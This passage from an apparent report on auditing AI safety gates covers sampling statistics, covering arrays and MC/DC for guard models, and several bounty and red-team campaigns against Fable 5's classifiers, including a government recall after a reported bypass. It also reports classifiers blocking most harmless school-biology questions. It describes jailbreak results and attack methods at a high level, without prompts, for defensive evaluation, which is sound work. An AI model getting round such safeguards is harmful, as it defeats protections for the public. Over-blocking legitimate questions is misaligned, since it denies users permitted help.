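In all the systems described so far, the developer fixes what the gate checks for before anyone uses it. Dynamic guards such as gpt-oss-safeguard and DynaGuard let the deployer choose this later. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard returns its reasoning along with the verdict, and DynaGuard can give either a quick verdict or one with an explanation.

Unlike a fixed classifier, such a guard can fail by ignoring the policy. A model trained on many examples of harmful content may flag what it has learned to treat as harmful, regardless of the rules. Testing it with a policy against violence wouldn't expose this problem, because the guard would flag violent content either way. An auditor can detect it with paired tests, which keep the content the same and change one rule. For example, if a games forum removes its ban on discussing cheats, the guard should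 stop flagging a post about cheats, and if the forum bans something harmless, such as naming a rival game, the guard should start flagging it.

The reverse test keeps the meaning of the policy and changes its wording. If p is the original policy and p′ is a faithful paraphrase, g(x, p) and g(x, p′) should agree for nearly all content x. Where they disagree, the outcome depends on phrasing that the policy's author probably never thought about. An auditor might vary the order of the rules, the length of the policy and exceptions to a rule ("no medical advice, except first aid").

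The model's written reasoning helps an auditor find misread rules, but it is also generated text and may not have caused the verdict. The auditor can get stronger evidence by changing the fact that the explanation relies on and checking whether the verdict changes.

Generating an explanation takes far more computing than applying a probe, which limits how often such a guard can run. The obvious remedy is a cascade, and Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's safeguards for high-harm subjects begin with a fast topic filter, which checks, for example, whether the content is related to biology. The deployer can rewrite a dynamic guard's policy in a minute, but a trained filter in front of it still checks for the old topics, so content that breaks a new rule may never reach the guard. After a policy change, an auditor should therefore send test content through the whole served system as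 well as directly to the guard, and record the exact policy text with every result.

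## The case for testing a planned spread of inputs

Software testers have long assumed that failures cluster. A program with a leap-year bug fails only on certain dates, so a tester includes those dates on purpose instead of waiting for one to turn up. Conditional controls also fail in clusters. Fable 5's first biology classifier blocked almost every question about biology but did not block holiday planning. An auditor can apply the software-testing approach by dividing the possible inputs into regions and deliberately testing each one.

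### How much a clean sample rules out

Suppose an auditor draws n requests at random from live traffic and the system handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is p, and the draws are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

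The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, so the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Medical researchers use the same rule for drug trials in which no patient had a given side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, but warns that seeing no events doesn't show that a drug is free of the effect. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for the effect. The same question applies to gates, because a sample counts as free of failures only if somebody would have noticed them.

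With no failures in 3,000 sampled requests, the bound is 0.1%. Suppose the control always fails in a region that makes up 0.1% of traffic. A random sample of 3,000 requests misses that region about 5% of the time, so a sample with no failures only just rules it out. If the control fails on half of the region's inputs, the sample contains no failures 22% of the time.

If the auditor instead draws 300 requests from inside the region and all of them pass, the failure rate there is below about 1%. Getting 300 requests from that region by sampling all traffic would take about 300,000 draws.

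Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The auditor decides how many tests each region gets, regardless of how common it is, and afterwards weights the results by each region's share of traffic, w:

$$p_{\text{overall}} = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

The tests within each region have to be independent, because 300 rewordings of one prompt provide little more evidence than a single test. The auditor also has to allow for the number of regions. If each of 20 bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 64%. To keep that overall chance at 5%, the auditor can allow each bound only a 0.25% chance of being wrong. This raises the bound after n clean tests from 3/n to about 6/n, so each region needs about 600 clean tests for a 1% bound.

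### How an average hides a region

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the new safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That same month, an outside tester gave the model 120 harmless exam questions, and it blocked 43. According to the write-up, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight MMLU subjects and sent each one separately through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The tester repeated the run with Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison, and it answered all 120.

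| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5's safeguards |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |

Anthropic's figure and the tester's can both be right. In the four subjects where the safeguards blocked anything, they stopped 43 of 60 questions, or 72%. If those subjects made up 5% of all questions and the safeguards blocked nothing else, the overall block rate would be 3.6%. The comparison is loose because Anthropic counted sessions, and a session can include many questions. But it shows how safeguards can block most of a biology teacher's questions and still have a low overall block rate.

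The tester's overall rate of 36% is also an average, and a less useful one than Anthropic's. It depends on the choice of eight subjects with 15 questions each, a mix that no real group of users would produce. Adding two more subjects like philosophy would have lowered it to 29%.

The results for single subjects are more informative, although 15 questions is a small sample. Zero blocks in 15 computer security questions is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%, using the exact formula, which is better than 3/n for so few tests. The write-up emphasizes that the safeguards blocked school biology more often than virology, but if the two rates were equal, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in ten. The gap between biology and philosophy is far too large to be due to chance. These calculations treat the first 15 questions in each file as a random sample, which they weren't.

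Most of the 43 blocks probably fell within the deliberate safety margin, so the test measured the side effects of a policy more than the rate of malfunction. Anthropic had announced that Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests, but in the test, blocked questions in Claude Code produced only an error message about a possible breach of the usage policy. According to the write-up, one such error can halt a larger automated job. A test plan should therefore vary both the subject of a request and the route by which it reaches the model.

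These rates apply to one configuration in June 2026. After the August update, Anthropic said that users should see far fewer fallbacks on educational questions, but that virology, toxicology and molecular design would still trigger them. Rerunning the same 120 questions would be an easy way to check this. If the update worked as described, the number of fallbacks should fall sharply for school biology and less for virology.

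Benchmark scores have the same problem. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, the share of prompts that fell back to the older model varied between benchmarks. It reached 100% on ProgramBench, so a score on that benchmark doesn't measure Fable 5's own performance.

### Covering combinations

Dividing inputs by one feature at a time can miss failures that occur only when two features combine. A gate might handle biology in English and cookery in Swahili correctly, yet miss harmful biology in Swahili because its training data had few examples of it. Testing every combination is difficult because there are so many. Five features of a request (subject, language, format, tone and length) with four values each make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and each extra feature with four values multiplies the total by four.

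Combinatorial testing needs fewer tests than trying every full combination because it requires only that each pair of values for any two features appear in at least one test. Five features form ten pairs, and each pair of features has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 160 to cover. One test covers ten of them, one for each pair of features. Sixteen tests could cover all 160, but only if no pair of values appeared twice.

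The table below shows such a set, with one test in each cell. The row gives the subject and the column the language, and the three digits indicate the format, tone and length, each from four options.

| | English | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | 1 1 1 | 2 3 4 | 3 4 2 | 4 2 3 |
| **Chemistry** | 2 2 2 | 1 4 3 | 4 3 1 | 3 1 4 |
| **Computer security** | 3 3 3 | 4 1 2 | 1 2 4 | 2 4 1 |
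| **Fraud** | 4 4 4 | 3 2 1 | 2 1 3 | 1 3 2 |

Every format appears once in each row and once in each column, so it is paired with every subject and every language. The same is true of tones and lengths. Each format also occurs with every tone. Format 1, for example, occurs with tones 1, 4, 2 and 3. No smaller set could cover every pair, because subject and language alone have 16 pairs.

Testers call such a set a covering array. *TestifAI* (2026), which applies the idea to deep learning, describes the general version, in which a "t-way" array covers all combinations of any t features and requires more testing as t grows. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several standalone tools that build these arrays, including ACTS and PICT.

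The 16 tests guarantee only that each pair of values appears together once. If a failure needs three particular values at once, the tests have a one-in-four chance of including that combination, and covering every triple would take at least 64 tests. A single test per pair is enough to catch a bug that always appears, but not a gate that misses one harmful request in ten. One feature can also mask others. If the gate blocks everything about biology, the four biology tests can't show whether language or tone affects its decisions. For a gate, a covering array works best as a first pass that shows where to draw the next 300 samples.

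Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how much combinations matter and how well covering arrays find them. They studied models that answer questions about pictures, which is a different task from guarding a model, but their experiment is unusually complete. They degraded the picture in 20 ways (five kinds of damage at four strengths), altered the wording of the question in 20 ways, and ran all 400 combinations on 1,500 questions. In one example, the picture was slightly blurred and the question had a few garbled letters. The model still gave the right answer, black, with either change alone, but answered brown with both.

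For the two Qwen models in the study, between 26% and 29% of the questions that passed under all 40 single changes failed under at least one combination of changes. Yet fewer than 0.6% of the individual tests of combinations failed. A developer who reported only the second figure would be accurate but would omit that more than a quarter of those questions could fail.

Wan and Wang then asked how many of the vulnerable questions a tester would find with only 25 combined tests per question:

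| Way of choosing the 25 tests | Vulnerable questions found (Qwen models) |
|---|---|
| At random | 43–44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53–57% |
| Harshest changes first | 65–68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% |

Covering arrays beat random choice, but testing first where failures usually occur worked better still. That order was learned from three other models and different pictures. An auditor could likewise use the results from one version of a classifier to decide what to test first on the next. This extrapolates from small open models' wrong answers about pictures, so it should be checked on gates.

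### Covering the logic of the gates

Programmers also measure how much of a program's own logic a set of tests exercises. Branch coverage requires each decision in the program to go both ways at least once. Each gate is a decision, so branch coverage for a stack of gates requires every gate to fire on at least one test and not fire on at least one other. Each gate that fires should also lead to the right intervention. The three new classifiers in Fable 5's launch announcement and the four access routes give up to 12 combinations of gate and route to check.

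Branch coverage is easy to satisfy with tests that prove little. Suppose that a system blocks a request if a probe and a second-stage classifier both fire, or if an older biology filter fires:

$$\text{block} = (\text{probe} \wedge \text{classifier}) \vee \text{filter}$$

A tester could cover both outcomes of the block-or-answer decision with just two requests, one that triggers the old filter and one that triggers nothing. Both tests would pass even if the probe were disconnected.

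Aircraft software has to meet a stricter standard. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. *Automated Unit Test Case Generation* (2025) notes that the aviation industry uses it to meet a standard called DO-178C, and *EQ-Robin* (2025) that certification in other safety-critical fields often requires it too. In its strict form, each condition needs a pair of tests that differ in that condition alone and have opposite outcomes. Four tests are enough for the rule above:

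| Probe fires | Classifier fires | Filter fires | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | block |
| no | yes | no | answer |
| yes | no | no | answer |
| yes | no | yes | block |

Comparing the top row with the next two shows that the probe and the classifier each matter. The bottom two rows differ only in the filter. With N conditions, the strict form needs at least N + 1 tests (*Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection*, 2025), so the number of tests needed grows slowly even for a stack with many conditions. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) reached full coverage with N + 1 tests on logical rules from the specification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

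This is harder with gates than with aircraft software. A programmer can set a variable to "no", but an auditor has to find a text that would trigger the classifier without triggering the probe. In a cascade, the classifier doesn't run on such a text, so the auditor has to run it separately.

Conditions can also be linked. In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the probe's score determines whether the classifier runs and then counts again towards the final score. The strict form of MC/DC is often impossible to satisfy when one condition appears twice in a rule. Masking MC/DC, a looser form, allows other conditions to change between the two tests as long as they can't affect the outcome. This suits gates better because rewording an input to lower one score will probably change the others too.

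Some papers come close to applying these measures to safety gates, mostly gates made of written rules, but there seems to be no published MC/DC result for a stack of trained classifiers. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a rule-based gate for AI agents that use software tools, leaves rule-coverage tests to future work. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) generates tests in which every condition for granting access holds, but MC/DC would also need tests in which just one condition fails. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) uses a coverage score that gives the share of listed items with at least one control, and warns that "coverage is not proof of security." *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) is the closest to ordinary practice. It recommends testing classifiers and filters one by one,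 then testing the whole system end to end.

Such a result would be worth having, but it would only test the code around the classifier. A trained classifier's decisions depend on millions of learned numbers, which have no branches to count. Fable 5's launch safeguards could have achieved full MC/DC and still blocked every school biology question.

### Coverage inside the model

Researchers have tried to fill that gap by measuring how much of a neural network's internal activity the tests cover. The oldest such measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons that at least one test activates above some level. A neuron that no test has activated might have an undetected fault, just as an untested line of code might.

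Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that this fails for safety tests on language models, because nearly all the neurons deal with things other than safety. They propose measuring coverage only along directions in the model's activations that relate to harm. They run 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of interest, through the model and record the activations in its middle layers. Principal component analysis, the technique that Lee and colleagues used to make a condition vector, then finds the 64 directions along which those activations vary most. For any new prompt x, the activation of direction j is

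$$f_j(x) = v_j \cdot \big(h(x) - \mu_0\big)$$

where h(x) is the model's activation, μ₀ the average over the 100 prompts and v_j the direction.

Six coverage scores follow from these numbers. The simplest is the share of the 64 directions that at least one test prompt pushes above a threshold. The second counts the directions that have been among the strongest for some prompt, and the third counts the levels of intensity the tests have reached. The remaining three concern combinations. One is the share of the 2,016 pairs of directions that some prompt activates together, which is pairwise coverage applied to internal directions instead of written features. The last two use clusters of prompts to measure whether the tests have reached each cluster and the sparse areas around it.

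To see whether the scores reward the right things, Wei and colleagues started with a set of harmful prompts and added different kinds of material to it. A good measure should rise when the additions are successful jailbreaks and hardly move when they are paraphrases or harmless instructions. These are the average changes over three open models and two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench:

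| Added to the test set | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron-level, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron-level, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |
| Paraphrases | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless instructions | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |

Harmless instructions raised neuron-level coverage twice as much as successful jailbreaks did on one collection and three times as much on the other. A developer could therefore improve a safety test's score by adding harmless instructions, such as recipes. Even when the researchers replaced some harmful prompts with harmless ones, the neuron-level score rose by 17% and 30%, while RACC fell by 5% and 10%.

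The difference matters when a tester uses coverage to choose prompts. Wei and colleagues mixed useful prompts from SorryBench with an equal number of paraphrases and harmless instructions, then used each measure to select half of the pool. Useful prompts made up 70% of the selection with RACC but only 25% with neuron-level coverage, which is worse than random selection.

RACC also has weaknesses. Paraphrases still raised it by 6.7% on ORBench, more than half as much as new harmful prompts did. On the Qwen model, two of the six scores were at or near their maximum before the researchers added anything, so they could barely rise. In one case study, the prompt that most increased pairwise coverage was a harmless question about how to protect user data from hackers. Wei and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the method needs access to activations, which outside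 auditors of commercial models rarely have.

The 100 starting prompts also determine what RACC can measure. A test set covering categories absent from those prompts scored about 25% lower than a matching test set. RACC's designers intended this, but it means that a high score is no evidence about kinds of harm that nobody thought to include in the prompts.

RACC also leaves a gap when auditing conditional controls, because it ignores harmless prompts by design, and half of such an audit is about harmless prompts that trigger a gate by mistake. An auditor could build a second set of directions from harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as school biology questions, and measure coverage of both sets. Gated steering would be the natural place to try this, since its gates already read the same kind of activations.

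### Letting failures guide the next test

All these methods fix the tests, or at least the regions, beforehand. Search-based testing instead uses the results so far to choose what to try next. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), a search-based system built at BMW and the Technical University of Munich, describes each test by features of content (such as the category of harm), style (such as politeness or slang) and perturbation (such as missing words). A language model turns a combination of these features into a prompt, the system under test answers, and another language model scores the answer from 0 for unsafe to 1 for safe.

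The search starts with 20 random combinations of features and favours those that produced the least safe answers. It swaps features between them, changes a few at random and tests the new combinations, repeating this cycle for two hours. The researchers compared the search with random choice, with ASTRAL, a tool that works through a table of feature combinations, and with a method that covers combinations of four features at a time.

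Across safety tests of six language models and tests of two in-car navigation assistants, STELLAR found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the baselines, and up to 4.3 times as many. On the safety tests alone, it found failures at 2.2 times the rate of the best baseline. The judge rated answers from GPT-5-Chat, the most resistant model, unsafe in 27% of STELLAR's tests.

ASTRAL beat both baselines, random choice and four-way coverage, on only two of the six models. On the other four, all three methods did about equally well. Covering combinations evenly therefore seems to have little advantage over picking them at random if the aim is to find as many failures as possible per hour.

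An audit also aims to learn which regions are safe, and the search did less well at this. Sorokin and colleagues grouped all the failures into clusters and counted how many clusters each method reached. On the four models where failures were easier to find, STELLAR reached 79% to 86% of the clusters and random choice reached 89% to 92%. On GPT-5-Chat, where failures were hardest to find, STELLAR was slightly ahead, with 98% against 96%. Once a search finds a region with many failures, it keeps testing there. Its failure rate also can't go into the weighted sum for overall risk, because its tests are no longer a random sample from any region.

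The size of the advantage is uncertain too. The judging model had an F1 score of 0.79 against 1,000 labelled answers, so it made a fair number of mistakes. Random testing picks up those mistakes at their natural rate, whereas a search for low scores will pick up more of the answers that the model wrongly scored low. The final count of failures came from the same model with a different prompt, and changing the prompt probably removes only some of the mistakes. People should check a sample of the failures by hand before anyone relies on the ratio.

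A gate removes part of this problem because there is a record of whether it fired. An auditor could start with real questions from teachers or nurses and search for variations that raise the gate's score, with a person confirming that each variation is still harmless. The same kind of search, applied to harmful requests, is automated red-teaming.

### Where the regions come from

This approach assumes that auditors can list the regions to test. An aircraft's software has a fixed set of conditions, but language has no agreed set of parts. One auditor might divide biology by level of study, another by organism and another by what the user seems to want. Each would get a different table of results, and "full coverage" would mean only that the tests covered that auditor's list. Wan and Wang covered every combination of ten kinds of damage they had chosen, and STELLAR searched within eight features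 for its safety tests. Neither could find a failure that depended on a feature outside its list.

If an auditor divides real traffic into regions, samples at random within each and weights the results correctly, the estimate of the overall rate is unbiased however the regions are drawn. Poorly drawn regions only make it less precise. Prompts that a language model writes to fit a description don't guarantee an unbiased estimate, because nobody knows how they compare with what users send. Covering arrays don't either, since they guarantee nothing about features they leave out.

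Another reply is to take the regions from the rules the control is meant to enforce. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Shield*, did this with 16 usage policies from nine AI companies and the prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents. Their system, POLARIS, splits each policy into single prohibitions, so that a ban on distributing drugs or firearms becomes two rules. It translates each rule into formal logic and links the people, objects and actions in the rules into a network. Paths through the network become scenarios, some combining several rules, and a language model turns these scenarios into test prompts. The system produced 28,660 prompts for about $70, and every prompt can be traced back to a rule.

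POLARIS covered 100% of the rules, but a rule counts as covered once a single prompt breaks it. By the 3/n reasoning, one passed test puts almost no limit on how often the control fails on that rule. A language model that checked the translation into logic rated it correct about 92% of the time, so some prompts may test a rule that nobody wrote. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that the tests can be no better than the policies, and that each test is a single message, not a conversation.

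The original objection applies again to their second measure of coverage, which counted a prompt from an existing benchmark as covered if one of their own prompts was close enough to it in meaning. For SOSBench, a set of hazardous science questions, coverage was 9%, 54% or 95%, depending on which of three cut-offs they used for "close enough". Anyone who reports coverage measured this way should give the cut-off and show how changing it affects the result.

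Still, written rules are a better starting point than an auditor's intuition, because developers, deployers and regulators can argue about the same list. They suit dynamic guards especially well, since these guards receive the rules as part of their input. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading language models and five guard models on policies of this kind and found the models far from reliable, particularly where one rule depended on another. Testing each rule by itself would miss failures that involve more than one rule, so the regions for a dynamic guard should include exceptions and pairs of interacting rules.

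An auditor can take the harmful regions from the policy, but needs other sources for the harmless regions that a gate might block by mistake. User complaints and fallback logs are obvious sources, and the outside tester found four such regions using only old exam questions. The auditor's list should also have a region for everything else, filled by random draws from traffic that fits no other region. If 3,000 of those draws show no failures, the failure rate in that traffic is below about 0.1%, at least until the traffic changes.

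## The case for attacking the system

Traffic changes when somebody wants to misuse a model, because that person chooses what to send. Suppose a control works perfectly in 999 of 1,000 equally common regions of input and always fails in the last one. Ordinary users run into the failure on 0.1% of their requests, but an attacker who has found the bad region can send every request from there. The weighted average used in stratified sampling gives the ordinary user's failure rate, whereas the attacker's is a maximum:

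$$p_{\text{attacker}} = \max_{k \in K} p_k$$

Here p_k is the failure rate in region k, and K is the set of regions the attacker has found. Only the difficulty of the search keeps the attacker's success rate below 100%. Red-teamers conclude that an audit should measure that difficulty in hours, skill, money or attempts.

Attackers can also try again. The security company Gray Swan publishes the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put that chance, for requests about chemical weapons, at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. A low rate per attempt gives little protection unless something else, such as banning accounts, limits the number of attempts.

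In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but FAR.AI did not break the safeguards on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The best argument for red-teaming is that a system can do very well on tests that don't involve a determined attacker, even if such an attacker can get past it quickly. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models try to exploit software flaws. One outside partner tried harmful single questions with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But testers at the UK AI Security Institute, working on the same launch version of the safeguards as that partner,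 got answers to single questions about cyberattacks within a few hours. Unlike a fixed list of old jailbreaks, the Institute's testers could adapt to what they saw. Anthropic reports all three results in the system card.

Red-teamers also attack the whole served system, including parts that nobody thought to list. During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around a classifier could work as jailbreaks even if the classifier was sound.

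### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to break the system described earlier, in which a probe passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. Testers could earn up to $35,000 for finding one approach that got detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a rubric built from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer succeeded if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score, and an approach that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

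In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the testers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. The claim that the system withstood universal jailbreaks is based on the fact that nobody found an approach that got answers to all eight questions. The paper also gives a looser definition, under which a universal jailbreak works consistently on a majority of the questions in a domain. The one vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight, so it seems to meet that definition.

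The researchers ran similar bounties on their earlier designs:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Probe plus classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the first design's rate, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The bounties also differed in the protected model and some of the questions. Their results are fair evidence that the exchange-based designs improved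 on the first design, but almost no evidence that the final system is harder to break than the cascade.

### Fable 5's cyber safeguards

Anthropic built its tests of Fable 5 around offensive tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or writing ransomware. It chose tasks that older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete. Otherwise, a tester's failure might mean only that the model couldn't do the task. The company distinguishes task-specific jailbreaks, which unblock one task, from universal ones, which unblock most or all cyber tasks.

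| Test | Target | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Automated tester | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
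| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an existing approach | One Firefox vulnerability exploited, plus some simpler tasks |

Another firm, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task and failed. None of the testers had found a universal jailbreak when Fable 5 launched.

The bounty results have limitations, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't rewind a conversation after the classifiers blocked it. About 98% of the attempts targeted Opus 4.8, whose safeguards used the same classifier as Fable 5's but a different probe, trained on Opus 4.8's activations. The private bounty targeted Fable 5, but it was brief, and its identity checks limited the number of attempts. Both successes in the public bounty were on the simpler tasks, which defenders also have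 reason to carry out.

The automated tester, a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals, could rewind. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8 with those models' default safeguards, so general incompetence doesn't explain its 5% on Fable 5. But Anthropic developed this tester as part of its work on the classifiers, and trained the classifiers on attacks from its internal automated red-teamers. Some of the drop may therefore have occurred because the classifiers were trained on similar attacks. A result from an automated tester whose attacks played no part in training would be useful.

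The 57% also matters because Opus 4.8 was the fallback model at launch, and the tester could get it to do most of these tasks. So the gate mainly denies attackers the abilities that Fable 5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks. It offers much less protection against the simpler tasks in the test set.

Anthropic expected the safeguards to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts. The Institute's testers got answers to single questions within hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task using software tools, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete long ones. The Institute called these results interim and was still working on its attack at the time of release. It also warned that the hours spent shouldn't be used to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the testers had to adapt their methods to longer tasks.

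### What a failed search proves

Dividing the two successes in the public bounty by 100,000 attempts gives 0.002%, but this is not a meaningful failure rate because it depends on how often participants repeat similar requests. The attempts took roughly 1,000 hours in total, or 36 seconds each on average, which suggests that most were small variations on the one before. Sending the same blocked request another 100,000 times would halve the rate without making anyone safer, and resending a request that worked would raise it just as meaninglessly.

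Time is a better unit. Suppose testers of a certain skill find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of λ per hour. If they find none in T hours, the 3/n rule carries over, and λ is below about 3/T with 95% confidence. For the 1,736 hours spent on Constitutional Classifiers++, which is less than one person's working year, the bound is about one success per 580 hours. At that rate, a thousand people working 30 hours each could still find about 50 universal jailbreaks.

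Hours of testing aren't independent either, since a tester can spend a hundred of them on one bad idea. The number of testers with different approaches may be the most informative figure, and developers should report it alongside the hours. If 30 such testers fail, the 3/n rule still allows for up to about 10% of similar testers to succeed.

These bounds apply only to attackers like those who did the testing. Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage cascade without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning an approach that gets every question answered. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. Human testers had achieved only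 one full success against them in over 3,700 hours. Trajectory Labs later spent about five days trying to apply that attack to safeguards like Fable 5's and got some answers to single questions, but found no universal jailbreak.

Money also limits a search. People will search for a $35,000 bounty only as long as the chance of winning it seems worth the effort, and an attacker who expects to gain more may search for longer.

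Outsiders may also never hear about a search that succeeded. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to disclose even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, unless it consents. So when a developer says that testers found nothing serious, the public usually cannot check the claim. Anthropic's newer programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 offers no payment, but anyone can submit a finding without signing such an agreement and can publish it after coordinating the timing with the company.

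The same article mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. It appeared five days after FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, listed that model as one of the two that held. Both findings can be true, because "held" refers to one test with one set of attackers and one budget.

A more basic limitation is that red-teaming measures only false negatives, so a gate that blocked every request would get a perfect score. Fable 5's wide safety margin probably helped it in these tests, which did not measure how many security professionals it turned away.

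### The June 2026 recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and by Friday night nobody outside the company could use either. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what happened in between. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

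The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

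Anthropic complied but objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, saying the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and the company said other public models could find them without any bypass. Its larger complaint was that a rule of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

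The government's side comes mostly from unnamed sources. One, described as familiar with the government's thinking, told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. An administration official said that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. On this view, even a small gap in the controls looked alarming because the model they protected was so powerful.

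Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She found the bypass easy, as Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune, but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. Its account of the review is less dismissive than its first statement, since it adds that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

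The company nevertheless trained the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but raises more false alarms for programmers. Because the classifier was trained to block that technique, the 99% figure doesn't show how likely it is to stop the next one. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

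On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. These were over 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. In October, Anthropic said in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models, by then including Fable 5.1, still blocked most cyber work, but that vetted professionals could apply for looser classifiers.

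### Grading a jailbreak

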